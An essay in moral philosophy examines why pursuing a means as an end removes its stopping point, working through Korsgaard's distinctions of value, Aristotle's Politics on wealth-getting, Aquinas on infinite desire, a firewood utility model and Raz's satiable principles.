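# Why a means pursued as an end has no built-in stopping point

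## Means, ends and the kinds of value

Suppose that Ruth and her colleague Martin do the same job for the same pay. Ruth wants the money because it pays for rent, food and evenings with friends. Martin wants the money itself, and he eats and sleeps so that he can go on earning it. Their lives may look alike for years despite this difference.

Ruth pursues money as a *means*, because it brings about something else she wants, while Martin pursues it as an *end*, for its own sake. Aristotle argued in the first book of his *Politics* that a person who wants a thing as a means wants only as much of it as the end requires, so turning the means into an end removes the limit. Whether he was right depends on exactly what the terms mean, and philosophers have used several of them loosely.

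A rough test for telling a means from an end, which will need a correction later, is to offer the person the result without the thing. If Ruth had the rent, the food and the evenings without the wage, she would lose nothing she cared about, but Martin would lose the wage he was working for. "Means" and "end" describe how a person wants a thing, so the same salary can be a means for Ruth and an end for Martin, and a person may also want something in both ways at once.

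*Instrumental value* is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. *Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake, whatever the source of that value ("final" does not mean last in time). *Intrinsic value* is the value a thing has because of its own nature, apart from its relations to other things. Many philosophers write "intrinsic" when they mean "final", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) defends that usage on grounds of tradition, but this report keeps the two terms separate.

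In a chain of instrumental goods, A is good because it leads to B, B because it leads to C, and so on to Z, which is good for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only Z adds any value to the world. If someone found a shorter route from A to Z that skipped half the steps, no value would be lost. This is why Ruth can give up the wage without regret once her rent and food are covered some other way.

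### Two distinctions in goodness

Philosophers commonly treat "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argued that the terms belong to two separate contrasts. One is between valuing a thing as an end (final value) and valuing it as a means (instrumental value). The other is between goodness a thing has in itself (intrinsic) and goodness it gets from some other source (extrinsic). A thing could therefore be good for its own sake and yet owe that goodness to its relations with other things.

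The best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, quoted at length in Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, suggests that we could now reasonably value the pen for its own sake, although it served its purpose long ago. A physically identical pen could not replace it, so its value lies in what it once did and who held it rather than in its materials. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) adds the examples of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and an untouched wilderness.

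Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, imagines a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of its association with his marriage. He therefore does not value it for its own sake. He does not value it for its effects either, although it may remind him of his wife at useful moments. Langton concludes that a person can value a thing for the sake of something else without treating it as a means, and she reserves "instrumental" for valuing a thing because of its effects.

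Tucker denies that even the pen has final value. He argues that if it did, it would be because the pen was instrumentally valuable, and it was instrumentally valuable because the good that the Proclamation did had value. This "because" is transitive, so the pen's value depends on the value of something else, which final value is not supposed to do. He calls the pen's value *sentimental value*. The argument is strong if one accepts that final value can never depend on the value of another thing, which is roughly what defenders of the pen deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for their position by allowing that a thing might have value in its own right because it is a means, and not merely derive value from what it leads to.

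We need not settle whether the pen deserves to be valued for its own sake, because a collector can want it for its own sake either way. Korsgaard's distinction matters more for the case of money. A banknote is money only because other people will accept it, so its value depends entirely on its relations to other things. If only intrinsic goods could be ends, it would follow that nobody can sensibly want money for itself, because money has no value in itself. That argument fails once we distinguish final value from intrinsic value, so anyone who thinks that Martin has gone wrong must find another.

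Korsgaard also describes a mixed case. People who want a mink coat will not exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka keeps out the cold better, so they do not want the coat merely as a means to warmth. Yet nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold. She says that people value such luxurious instruments, including enamelled frying pans, for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. This condition excludes pans that cannot cook, but it does not determine how many pans are enough. For a cook who wanted pans only for cooking, the number of dishes on the stove would determine that.

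### Pursuing an end and its being worth pursuing

An observer could establish from Martin's choices that he pursues money as an end, but those choices do not settle whether money is worth pursuing as an end, which is a question about value. The two are easy to confuse, and Korsgaard's paper partly does so, since she explains ends and means by how people value things but intrinsic and extrinsic goodness by how things have value. Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, a blog discussion of her paper, took this mismatch as a sign that something had gone wrong. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report a similar complaint from the philosopher Bengt Brülde.

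Langton's solution is to ask two questions about everything. The first is whether it has value in itself or from another source, such as its effects. The second is whether people value it for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The answers often don't match. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew of it and could value it. A child may love a teddy bear for its own sake even though, in Langton's example, the bear has no value at all. Her miser foolishly values money for its own sake, although its value is instrumental.

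Korsgaard's more recent account of goodness also separates these questions. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she holds that to call something good is to have decided that it is worth realising, promoting or protecting, at least where one can do so by a right action. She also holds that whatever is good must be good *for* someone, but she does not think everything good for someone is worth promoting. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for a would-be assassin, but other people need not help him acquire them.

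On some theories of value, there is no gap between desiring something as an end and its being good as an end. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard uses "subjectivism" for views that identify good ends by some psychological state, such as pleasure or desire. In its simplest form, subjectivism makes any object of desire good. Martin desires money for its own sake, so on this view money is good as an end, at least for him, and he is making no mistake. More careful versions count only the desires that would survive reflection or better information, so Martin could still be wrong by his own standards.

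The argument about stopping points needs both a claim about the structure of what someone wants and a claim about its value. The structural claim is that no amount of money would complete an aim like Martin's, and this is true or false whatever money is worth. The claim that he has gone wrong is an evaluation, and it also needs the premise that money is not worth having as an end. Someone could accept the structural claim and see nothing wrong with Martin's aim, as they might see nothing wrong with endlessly collecting stamps. Someone could also be sure that money is worth nothing in itself without knowing how any actual person behaves.

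### Producing an end and being part of it

A means can bring about its end in two ways. A *productive* means causes its end, as taking a drug causes recovery. The two are separate events, and a patient who recovered without the drug would have all that she wanted. A *constitutive* means is part of its end, as playing the slow movement of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Some philosophers use the word "means" only for causes; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the relation of part to whole among the ways in which a thing might be good because of something else without being a means to it. This report uses the word for both relations, because in both cases a person does one thing for the sake of another.

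The rough test from earlier does not work for constitutive means. A pianist offered the sonata without its slow movement will refuse, because nothing without that movement would count as the sonata. Her refusal does not show that she wants the movement for its own sake. To find that out, we can ask whether she would still want to play it if it belonged to no sonata. She may well say yes, since a person can love a movement both as a part and by itself. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a short blog essay, makes a related distinction between valuing an object non-instrumentally and making it one's ultimate concern, because the object may matter through what it contributes to something larger.

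Both kinds of means can take an amount from their end, though they take it differently. The dose of a drug depends on its effects, and more of it is pointless or harmful once the patient is well. The amount of the slow movement depends on the composition of the whole. The sonata calls for it once, and a pianist who played it five times in a row on the night would not have played more of the sonata. (Practising it forty times beforehand is a productive means again.)

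The same holds for earning. A third colleague, Irene, might think that supporting herself by her own work is part of living decently. She would turn down free rent just as Martin would, so an observer using only the rough test would group them together. But she wants to support herself, and that takes a wage of a certain size. Earning is part of the life she wants, and that life still determines how much she needs to earn.

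Some things are good because they indicate something else, without causing it or being part of it. A clear result from a medical test is good news because it indicates that the patient is healthy, though it does not make her healthy. This relation matters when people pursue a measure instead of what it measures.

### Where reasons stop and where pursuit stops

If a person wants one thing for the sake of another, we can ask why she wants the other. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. At some point the answer is that something is just good. Aristotle gives the classical argument that such a series must end. In book I, chapter 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on to infinity and desire would be "void and objectless".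 Bridle-making serves horsemanship, and horsemanship serves war; if war served something further, and so on without end, nobody would have a reason to make a bridle. Chapter 7 sorts ends by why people choose them. People choose wealth and flutes for the sake of other things. They choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, but they never choose happiness for the sake of anything else.

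Aristotle's regress argument has two gaps. First, a chain of reasons could run in a circle, as it would for someone who worked only to eat and ate only to work. Aristotle does not mention this possibility in chapter 2, although his complaint seems to apply to it too, since a circle gives the activities in it no more point than an infinite series would. Second, even if every chain ends somewhere, they need not all end in the same place, so the regress alone does not establish the single highest good that Aristotle wants.

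Other philosophers deny that a chain of means must lead to a final end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another, and Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is extrinsic, since we could never know that a thing had intrinsic value even if it did. The encyclopedia's reply to Beardsley is that something might have intrinsic value even if we can't know that it does. Dewey's point is better, but it has little effect on the argument here. What Ruth wants for its own sake at thirty may serve something else at fifty, but at any given time she still wants something for its own sake, and the question of how much to pursue concerns her aims at that time.

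The amount, if any, at which someone stops pursuing a thing is a separate matter from the end at which their reasons stop. An amount is a *stopping point* if the aim itself gives no reason to get more than that. This excludes other things that make people stop, such as tiredness, the office closing or the claims of other things they care about. If Ruth's rent, food and evenings cost 2,000 a month and she wants money for nothing else, 2,000 a month is her stopping point. She might keep working past it from habit or because her employer insists, but not for the reason that brought her to work.

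Ruth wants money for the sake of something else, and that purpose can determine how much is enough. Martin wants money for its own sake, so he has no further purpose by which to judge the amount. The word "end" hides this because it suggests a point at which a person can stop. A person's justification stops at an end, but that alone doesn't determine how much of it is enough.

Both halves of the contrast have exceptions. The purpose behind a means may itself have no limit, and then it doesn't determine how much of the means is enough. If Ruth wanted her wages for security against every possible misfortune, 2,000 would not be enough, and perhaps no sum would be. And some ends specify an amount. A woman who wants to swim the Channel once, for no further reason, has an end in the full sense, and she has achieved it when she reaches the beach at Calais.

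## Aristotle's argument that ends limit means

In *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether getting wealth is part of managing a household. In chapter 8 of the first book, he decides that they are different arts, or skilled practices, because getting wealth provides the things that a household manager uses. That leaves open how much wealth a household should get. The Athenian statesman Solon had written in a poem that human riches have no fixed limit. Aristotle replied that they do have one, like the instruments of every other art.

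### No art needs unlimited tools

In chapter 8, Aristotle argues that riches have a limit because they are a collection of instruments for use in a household or a state, and no art has instruments that are unlimited in number or size. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in *Commentary on Aristotle's Politics*, gives the example of a smith, who has neither an unlimited number of hammers nor a hammer of infinite size.

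Taken literally, the smith example proves very little, because nobody has an infinite amount of anything. Martin's savings are as finite as Ruth's. Aristotle needs the stronger claim that the smith's work determines how many hammers are enough. If three sizes will do for everything he makes, he has no use for a fourth. Meikle (1996), in *Aristotle on Business*, reads the chapter this way. He points out that the Greek word *autarkeia*, which translators often render as "self-sufficiency", mainly means "having enough" in this passage. A household has enough when its goods provide for the ends they serve.

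In the first chapter of Book VII, Aristotle adds that everything useful is useful for something, so having more than that amount must either harm its owner or do him no good. The fourth hammer does the smith no good, while too much money can harm its owner, at least if he has to spend his life getting it. Drawing on the political theorist William James Booth, DesRoches (2014) argues in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit* that making money beyond the needs of the household uses up the leisure on which friendship and political life depend. Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, goes further and interprets the passage to mean that possessions that contribute nothing to virtuous activity are no longer goods at all.

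The claim in Book VII is about the value of the excess, and it holds whether or not the owner wants more. A smith who buys another hammer when he already has more than he can use satisfies a desire but gains nothing. Aristotle rarely separates what people want from what is good for them, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting him.

### The same money, used for different ends

In chapter 9, Aristotle describes a second way of getting wealth, which he blames for the idea that wealth has no limit. He says that every possession has two uses. The owner of a shoe can wear it or exchange it, and wearing is its proper use. Exchange began because some people had too much of one thing and too little of another, and while people bartered only for necessities, they stopped when they had enough. Coins helped people trade with distant places, since iron and silver are easier to carry than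 most necessities. Traders then learned by experience which exchanges brought the greatest profit.

Meikle explains why profit-making, unlike exchange for use, has no built-in stopping point. A farmer who sells corn to buy wine has finished once he has the wine. A trader who buys goods to sell them for more money has just as much reason to reinvest the larger sum as he had to invest the smaller one.

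Aristotle calls the farmer's kind of acquisition natural and the trader's unnatural, but he does not think that money or exchange is itself contrary to nature. Murgier (2023), in *Ambiguïtés de l'oikonomia dans la pensée pratique d'Aristote*, stresses that both began as ways of meeting needs, and that the unnatural art arose when people combined them to make a profit. Even profit is acceptable to Aristotle when it serves something else. He tells with approval the story, which Thakkar mentions, of the philosopher Thales, who cornered the local market in oil presses to advertise philosophy's contempt for money.

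Aristotle says people confuse the natural and unnatural arts of acquiring wealth because both use money. The household manager uses it for a further end, while the money-maker's end is to accumulate it. So some people come to believe that the purpose of household management is to increase their money without limit, or at least never to lose any. Fermani (2016) finds a different psychological attitude behind each art. In one, practical wisdom directs the desire for wealth towards something else. In the other, the desire is its own end and has no bounds. She concludes that, for Aristotle, neither wealth nor its pursuit is evil in itself.

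Aristotle makes the argument about limits in the middle of this discussion, where he compares moneymaking with medicine. Doctors pursue health without limit, and people who practise other arts pursue their own ends in the same way, because they want to achieve them as completely as they can. But "of the means there is a limit, for the end is always the limit". Suppose that 10 milligrams of a drug will cure a patient, 20 will do no more for him, and 40 will damage his liver. His doctor stops at 10 milligrams because more of the drug would not make him healthier, but she sets no limit on how healthy he should be.

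### The argument in four steps

Aristotle's remarks about instruments, medicine and money add up to an argument that he never sets out in one place:

1. A person who wants something as a means wants it in the amount that the end calls for.
2. That amount is finite.
3. A person who wants something as an end wants it without limit.
4. So a person who turns a means into an end comes to want it without limit.

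Premise 1 is the principle that the end is the limit of the means. Premise 2 comes from Aristotle's remarks about instruments in chapter 8, and premise 3 from his comparison with medicine. He draws the conclusion only for money, saying that the end of money-making is riches "of the spurious kind" and that this end has no limit.

The conclusion that the person now wants the thing without limit follows from premise 3 alone. If people want every end without limit, then they want a former means without limit once it becomes an end, whatever they wanted before. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show that the desire used to have a limit, which the change removed. Someone who doubted premise 2 could therefore still believe that Martin's desire for money has no limit, but not that Ruth's must have one. Doubts about premise 3 are more serious, because without it there is no argument for the conclusion.

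"Without limit" can also mean either only that the aim gives no reason to stop at any particular amount, or that it gives the person a reason to want more however much she has. Aristotle's own explanation fits neither meaning perfectly. *Of God and His Creatures*, an English edition of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, translates him in a note as saying that every art seeks its end to infinity, "wishing to secure it to the utmost". The note infers that the golden mean, Aristotle's rule of avoiding both excess and deficiency, does not apply to a last end. Yet a doctor could secure a patient's health to the utmost and then have nothing left to do for him. If so, a person can want an end as completely as possible without always wanting more of it, and premise 3 is too strong for some ends.

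### Aquinas on infinite desire

Aquinas gave the argument a more exact form in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether concupiscence is infinite*. "Concupiscence" roughly means desire for what pleases us. Aristotle had compared arts and their instruments, but Aquinas writes directly about what people desire.

Aquinas's version of premise 1 is better than Aristotle's. In the Latin text of *Whether concupiscence is infinite*, people desire a means in the measure that suits the end. A limit suggests only a maximum, but a measure also implies a minimum, and it can change. If Ruth's rent goes up by 200 a month, so does the wage she wants. Aristotle would agree about the minimum, since according to DesRoches he thinks a person needs a certain amount of wealth to escape a life of toil, and cannot fully flourish with wealth above a certain maximum.

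Aquinas also gives a reason for premise 3, which Aristotle had supported mainly with the example of medicine. People desire an end such as health for its own sake, so they desire greater health more, and so on to infinity. Aquinas compares this with an old theory of vision on which white things dilate the sight. If a thing does this simply because it is white, a whiter thing does it more. Similarly, if money itself attracts Martin, a larger sum contains more of what attracts him. The comparison works only for things that come in degrees or amounts, so it does not show that the Channel swimmer, who wants to reach Calais, has a reason to want anything beyond it.

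Aquinas follows Aristotle in concluding from this that people who make riches their end desire them infinitely, while people who want riches for the necessities of life desire only a finite amount, enough to meet those needs. He adds that the same applies to the desire for any other thing. Aristotle was discussing household management and did not need to say this. With Aquinas's addition, the argument covers reputation, hammers and anything else that someone might first want for a purpose and later want for itself.

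Some of the precision comes from Aquinas's replies to objections. One objection is that nobody could desire the infinite, because whatever people desire has the character of an end, and where there is infinity there is no end. Aquinas replies that the object of any actual desire is finite. He takes his definition of an infinite quantity from Aristotle's *Physics*: however much we take from it, something always remains to take. So for every sum *x*, Martin would rather have some larger sum *y*, but he never wants an infinite sum. Ruth's desire, by contrast, stops at 2,000 a month.

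Another objection is that an infinite desire could never bring delight, since the person would never reach the last thing he desired. Aquinas answers that people delight in each thing they get, even if they never get everything they want. So Martin may enjoy every pay rise even though, if the argument is right, no sum will complete his aim.

The same article also explains infinite desire in a way that does not depend on means and ends. Aquinas distinguishes natural desires, for what the body requires, from desires that follow reason. Natural desires are finite at any one time, since nobody wants infinite food or drink. They are infinite only in succession, because a person who has eaten will be hungry again tomorrow. Reason, however, can go on without end, as when we add numbers or extend a line. A person who desires riches may therefore want to be as rich as possible, rather than rich up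 to some point.

Reason can go on counting without limit, but this shows only that a desire for money *can* continue past any amount. Aquinas claims no more than this when he says that someone who desires riches "may" desire to be as rich as possible. Ruth's desire for a wage also follows reason, since the body has no appetite for banknotes, yet she wants only 2,000 a month. To explain why Martin's desire continues and Ruth's does not, Aquinas needs the difference between wanting money as an end and wanting it as a means.

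Aquinas's two explanations also conflict over food. If a hungry man wants dinner for its own sake, the argument from ends implies that he wants it infinitely, while the argument from nature implies that he wants one dinner. Aquinas could reply that the man really wants food as a means to nourishment. That seems right about some dinners, but people seem to want others simply for pleasure.

### Why having no limit is not the fault

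The comparison with medicine creates the main difficulty in interpreting Aristotle. He clearly disapproves of money-making as an end, and he seems to hold its limitlessness against it. Yet he says that doctors also pursue health without limit, and he does not think they are wrong to do so, as he would have to if limitlessness were enough to condemn an aim.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle takes up the Pythagorean idea that evil is unlimited and good is limited. Meikle holds that this idea always applies to means, but not to the ends that make up a good life, such as health. The objection to money-making must then be that money is a means and the money-maker wrongly treats it as an end.

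When Aristotle considers in the *Ethics* which kind of life might be best, he rejects the life of money-making. People choose it under compulsion, he says, and wealth is not the good we are looking for because it is useful for the sake of something else. He does not object that wealth has no limit. Murgier attributes this omission to Aristotle's belief that genuine wealth, the kind that serves a household, does have a limit. She still connects the perversion of commercial money-making with its unlimited end. Thakkar argues instead that money-making is bad because it turns what is naturally a means into an end, and that it is limitless because it treats accumulation as an end.

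Thakkar's order seems better because it lets Aristotle keep the comparison with medicine. If premise 3 is true, pursuing money without limit is one sign of pursuing it as an end. This sign points to a fault only if money is unfit to be an end. Pursuing health without limit is no cause for concern, because health is fit to be an end.

Money's usefulness alone cannot rule it out as an end, because Aristotle counts honour and pleasure as ends although they also serve happiness. This is a problem for DesRoches's reply to an imagined money-maker who insists that making money without limit is worthwhile in itself. DesRoches thinks Aristotle can refute him by pointing out that money is useful for something else.

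Thakkar's reconstruction adds more of what the argument needs. A sum of money is a capacity to acquire useful things, and useful things have value only when they support virtuous activity, so money is two steps removed from what makes it worth having. In Aristotle's view, honour and pleasure can be parts of a happy life, while money can only buy things that help with one. This is a much better reason for treating money differently, but it depends on Aristotle's account of the good life, which Martin may not accept. He can agree with every step of the numbered argument and still reply that he is glad to want money without limit.

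Meikle adds another kind of difference between money and health. Wealth in the form of money has no limit from outside, because the money-maker does not subordinate it to any end. It also has no limit of its own, because it is purely a quantity, and one pile of money differs from another only in size. Health is a condition of a body, so a doctor can say something about what it would be for a patient to be fully well, while Martin could not describe what it would be to be fully rich. If this is right, Aristotle's comparison holds only in part, because doctors and money-makers both pursue their ends as far as they can, but only doctors have some idea of how far that is.

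### What sets the limit

Scholars have also disagreed about whether Aristotle believed in a natural limit to wealth at all, a dispute DesRoches reviews. The historian Joel Kaye argues that he did not, since Aristotle saw no limit in people's actual desire for riches and inferred that money was not natural. The economist S. Todd Lowry holds that there is a limit, which operates as long as people seek money only to buy goods they will use. Lowry also suggests that one might explain the limit in material terms, without appealing to virtue. DesRoches replies that the good life sets the limit, and that it applies to everyone capable of living well, which for Aristotle meant free adult men. A virtuous head of a household will respect the limit, but others may exceed it.

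The text supports both Lowry and DesRoches, partly because they describe different limits. Lowry's limit, the one in the four-step argument, depends on what a person wants, and it disappears when the person stops wanting money for use. DesRoches describes a limit on how much is worth having, which Martin's change of aim does not change. Martin has lost the first limit and is exceeding the second. Aristotle believed in both, since he says in chapter 9 that all getters of wealth increase their money without limit, even though from one point of view all riches must have one. Kaye is right about what Aristotle observed, but that observation is compatible with the limit set by the good life.

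Earlier commentators suspected that Aristotle had no real argument here. W. D. Ross attributed Aristotle's view of trade largely to the ordinary Greek prejudice against it. He also objected that people could pursue wealth for its own sake before money existed, by accumulating goods. Meikle answers that Ross has mistaken an analysis of an activity for a complaint about greed. Aristotle knew that people could be greedy without coins. He argued that trading for profit has no built-in end, so people who engage in it will behave greedily whatever their characters.

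Meikle is right about Aristotle's subject in chapter 9, but the four-step argument also partly supports Ross. If premise 3 is true, a farmer who hoarded grain for its own sake would also want it without limit, even if no money were involved. Aquinas's extension of the argument to all objects of desire implies the same.

Meikle also discusses what happens to other activities when money becomes the end. The purpose of courage is to inspire confidence, that of a general's art is victory and that of a doctor's is health, but Aristotle says some people turn all of these into means of getting wealth. In Meikle's example, a doctor who practises partly for money has two ends. At best she gives health the greater weight, and at worst she gives it as little as she can. Even then she cannot ignore health altogether, because treatment below a certain standard would no longer make her money.

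Premise 1 fits this last doctor exactly. She wants her patients' health as a means, so she wants only as much of it as her income requires. According to the argument, people who turn a means into an end remove its limit. This doctor has turned an end into a means, which gives health a limit it did not have for her colleague with the 10-milligram dose.

### Living and living well

Aristotle says people pursue money without limit because they are intent on living and not on living well. Their desire for life is unlimited, so they want unlimited means of satisfying it. Others aim at a good life but identify it with bodily pleasures. Since these pleasures seem to depend on property, they become absorbed in getting wealth, and because they want pleasure to excess, they look for an art that will supply the excess.

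Murgier regards this as a diagnosis of a mistake about ends. In this chapter Aristotle traces the trouble to people who put all their effort into living when they should be concerned with living well, though elsewhere in the *Politics* he mentions that appetite is infinite by nature. A good life needs property for particular purposes, such as generosity to friends or public duties, and someone with those purposes can estimate what they cost. Someone who aims only to survive can't make such an estimate, because he can always store another year's grain against famine.

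This diagnosis does not quite match the four-step argument, because the man with the grain still wants it as a means of staying alive, not as an end. He wants ever more of it because no amount makes him safe. Murgier, following the scholar Eckart Schütrumpf, takes Aristotle to be using the relation between ends and instruments again here, so that when the end is unlimited, the instruments are too. But that contradicts premise 2, which says that the amount an end calls for is finite. Chapter 9 therefore describes two ways in which someone might want money without limit, either as an end or as a means to something that no amount of money will secure.

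Aristotle does not clearly separate people who accumulate because they fear hunger from people who want the money itself. Perhaps this is because he is explaining where the disposition to accumulate comes from, and a person might start with the fear and end up wanting the money. The rough test for telling a means from an end would separate the two. If hunger were no longer possible, the frightened man could stop storing grain that afternoon, but Martin, who wants the money itself, would still go to work the next morning.

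## Are ends really pursued without limit?

Premise 3 of the four-step argument is that people want their ends without limit. The Channel swimmer is an exception, because she has nothing left to want once she reaches Calais. We can't save the premise by assuming that she really wants achievement, of which there is always more to be had. Some swimmers do want that, and they sign up for a longer crossing, but she wanted to cross the Channel once. Many other ordinary ends have limits too.

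### Four kinds of ends

Some ends have a *threshold*. A man who wants to finish *Middlemarch* as an end in itself has a reason to read every page, but no reason to keep reading once he has finished. He may read the novel again, but then he is pursuing a different end.

Others have a *right amount*, and a person can have too much as well as too little. For example, a healthy body temperature is about 37 degrees, while 40 is a fever and 34 is dangerously cold, so a person who wants to be well for its own sake does not want to be as warm as possible. Similarly, a pianist who wants to play a slow movement at the right tempo does not want to play it any slower than that.

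A third group has *diminishing but endless returns*. A woman who wants to understand her town's history for its own sake will learn more from the first five books than from the next fifty, but she may still learn something from the fifty-sixth.

Finally, an end can have *constant returns*, so that each addition matters as much as the one before. Martin wants money this way if his millionth pound pleases him as much as his first. This need not be a sign of obsession, since someone who cares about saving lives may reasonably think that the thousandth person she rescues matters as much as the first.

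Premise 3 is false for ends that have a threshold or a right amount. It is true for ends with diminishing or constant returns, at least in the sense that someone with such an end always has a reason to get more. But the local historian's reason becomes very weak after fifty books, while Martin's never weakens, and this difference matters a lot once either of them cares about anything else.

### Wanting something to the utmost

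Aristotle says that doctors seek health to the utmost, which could mean that they want to attain it perfectly or that they want ever more of it. Only the second aim has no stopping point, because the first stops at perfect health, even if nobody ever reaches it.

Health seems to be an end that can be perfectly attained. Aquinas claims in *Whether concupiscence is infinite* that people always desire greater health. This fits well enough a patient with a temperature of 40°C, who would prefer 39, and would prefer 38 to 39. But at 37 he no longer wants it lower, and lowering it further would make him ill again. He wanted to be well, and he seemed to want more at every step only because he was not well yet.

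Even Aquinas's comparison with whiteness has this structure, since no surface could be whiter than one that reflected all the light falling on it.

One could object that health has no such upper limit, since a person might always be fitter or live another year. If health includes length of life, it is partly open-ended, and a doctor who pursues it has more in common with Martin than Aristotle supposed. I doubt that Aristotle meant health in this sense. His doctor treats a sick person until that person is well, and the example contrasts with money-making only if being well is a state a patient can reach.

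### Firewood as a means and as an end

A small model helps show what causes people to stop. Nora heats a cabin with a wood stove. Suppose that *x* logs a week give her warmth worth 100(1 − e^(−x/10)), where *e* is a constant, roughly 2.718, on a scale that lets us compare warmth with other things she values. The curve rises steeply at first, then flattens as it approaches 100. Her first log is worth about 9.5, her tenth about 3.9 and her twenty-third about 1.05. If getting each log takes money or trouble equivalent to 1 on this scale, she should get the twenty-third but not the twenty-fourth, which would add only 0.95. Calculus gives the same answer, since the slope of the curve, 10e^(−x/10), equals 1 when *x* is about 23.

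Her neighbour Otto never burns his logs, because he wants them for their own sake. If each log is worth 2 to him and costs 1, every log leaves him better off by 1, even the millionth, so he never has a reason to stop. The four-step argument implies this for someone who pursues as an end what other people use as a means.

But suppose that x logs are worth 100 ln(1 + x) to Otto, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises forever but more and more slowly. His ninety-ninth log is then worth slightly more than 1 and his hundredth slightly less, so he stops at 99. He still wants logs as an end and has no purpose for them. We have changed only how quickly the value of an extra log falls as he collects more.

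If the logs are free, Otto no longer has any reason to stop at 99, nor Nora at 23. With 100 logs her warmth is within 0.005 of its maximum, but another log would still bring it slightly closer. Without a cost, a person stops only if the curve goes flat or turns down. Nora's curve turns down if her cabin can overheat. The formula 10x − x²/4 describes this case. It starts as steeply as her original curve, peaks at 100 with 20 logs, and then falls as the room gets too hot.

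| Why the person wants logs | Value of *x* logs | Stops at, if a log costs 1 | Stops at, if logs are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| For warmth | 100(1 − e^(−x/10)) | 23 | never |
| For warmth, in a cabin that can overheat | 10x − x²/4 | 18 | 20 |
| For their own sake | 2x | never | never |
| For their own sake | 100 ln(1 + x) | 99 | never |

Strictly speaking, a stopping point is a number at which the aim itself gives no reason to get more, so only the 20 counts. At 23 logs, Nora's wish for warmth still gives her a reason to get another, but the downside of getting it outweighs that reason. Otto could also have a stopping point if he wanted a woodpile of exactly 20 logs under his window and disliked the look of a bigger one.

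So whether there is a stopping point depends on how value changes with quantity and on what it takes to get more, not, as the argument claims, on whether the thing is wanted as a means. Nora can want logs as a means and have no stopping point, while Otto can have one even though he wants logs as an end.

A defender of Aristotle could reasonably reply that Nora's curve bends because a cabin can only get so warm, while Otto's logarithm looks arbitrary. If Otto likes logs simply because they are logs, the hundredth should be worth as much to him as the first, since it is just as much a log. This is Aquinas's argument about whiteness, and it has some force here. When an end consists of identical units, and the person cares only that they are units of that kind, we should expect constant returns.

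Most ends do not consist of identical units, though. A person can care more about having one friend than about having a fortieth, without wanting friends as a means to anything. Even when the units are identical, a person can care less about each additional one without contradiction. The reply therefore makes premise 3 plausible for a narrow class of ends. Money is in that class if Meikle is right that one sum differs from another only in size.

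### Competing ends

The model gave every log a cost of 1, but Otto's costs will rise as the pile grows, because much of the cost comes from the other things he wants. An hour he spends getting logs is an hour he does not spend with his daughter, and the fewer hours he has left for her, the more each one matters. If the first log costs him 0.1, the second 0.2 and so on, the twentieth costs 2 and the twenty-first 2.1. Even if every log is worth 2 to him, he has no reason to get the twenty-first.

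John Dewey saw a closer connection than this between an end and what must be given up for it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people cannot judge an end sensibly apart from the means of getting it. His illustration is Charles Lamb's comic essay on the origin of roast pork, in which people discover the taste when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down more houses to have it again. Dewey says this would not be absurd if the value of an end had nothing to do with its means.

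A reader could accept the joke but reject its moral, saying that the pork tastes as good as ever and is simply not worth burning houses for. On either description the villagers should stop burning houses, so the choice between them makes no difference to how much to pursue. But Dewey's description better fits how people change. Someone who has considered what an ambition requires often finds that he no longer wants it as he did, and not merely that he would have to give up too much for it.

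In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey says that arithmetic as well as poetry ought at some time to be a good that pupils appreciate for its own sake. In his view, people need to weigh one good against another only when the two compete. A pupil can therefore be wholly absorbed in a poem, without thinking about how much poetry would be enough, and still stop reading when the arithmetic lesson begins.

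This limit applies only to people who have several ends. Martin's only end is money, so he gives up nothing he cares about when he loses touch with his friends, and no competing end can hold him back. The four-step argument does not distinguish between making money an end and making it one's only end, but the second change removes far more of what would hold a person back. Somebody who loved money for its own sake, and also loved her children and the cello, might work no more hours than Ruth.

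### Satiable principles

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that the most important ends in ethics have limits. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, quotes his claim from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are all "diminishing and satiable principles". A principle is satiable if people can meet it completely, and insatiable if they could always satisfy it to a higher degree. A principle is diminishing, roughly, if the reason to do more weakens as people come closer to meeting it.

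Raz thinks the principle of making people happy is satiable, but the principle of maximising pleasure is not. He criticises the utilitarian tradition for interpreting the first in terms of the second, and various egalitarian projects for treating insatiable principles as fundamental. If Raz is right about happiness, premise 3 fails for what Aristotle regarded as the highest end. Aristotle should have been willing to accept this, because he says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the highest good makes life desirable and lacking in nothing, and it is hard to see what more of the same could add to such a life.

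Edward argues that Raz cannot hold this view consistently. In a later article, Raz discusses a lifeguard who sees three people drowning on one side and two on the other and cannot reach both groups. Raz says that the lifeguard has reason to save all five, because each life has value. Since he can't, he should come as close as possible, which means saving the three. Edward replies that this allows reason to make impossible demands. He thinks the obvious motive for believing in satiable principles is that we ought to do only what we can do, so a philosopher who accepts impossible demands can no longer rule out insatiable principles.

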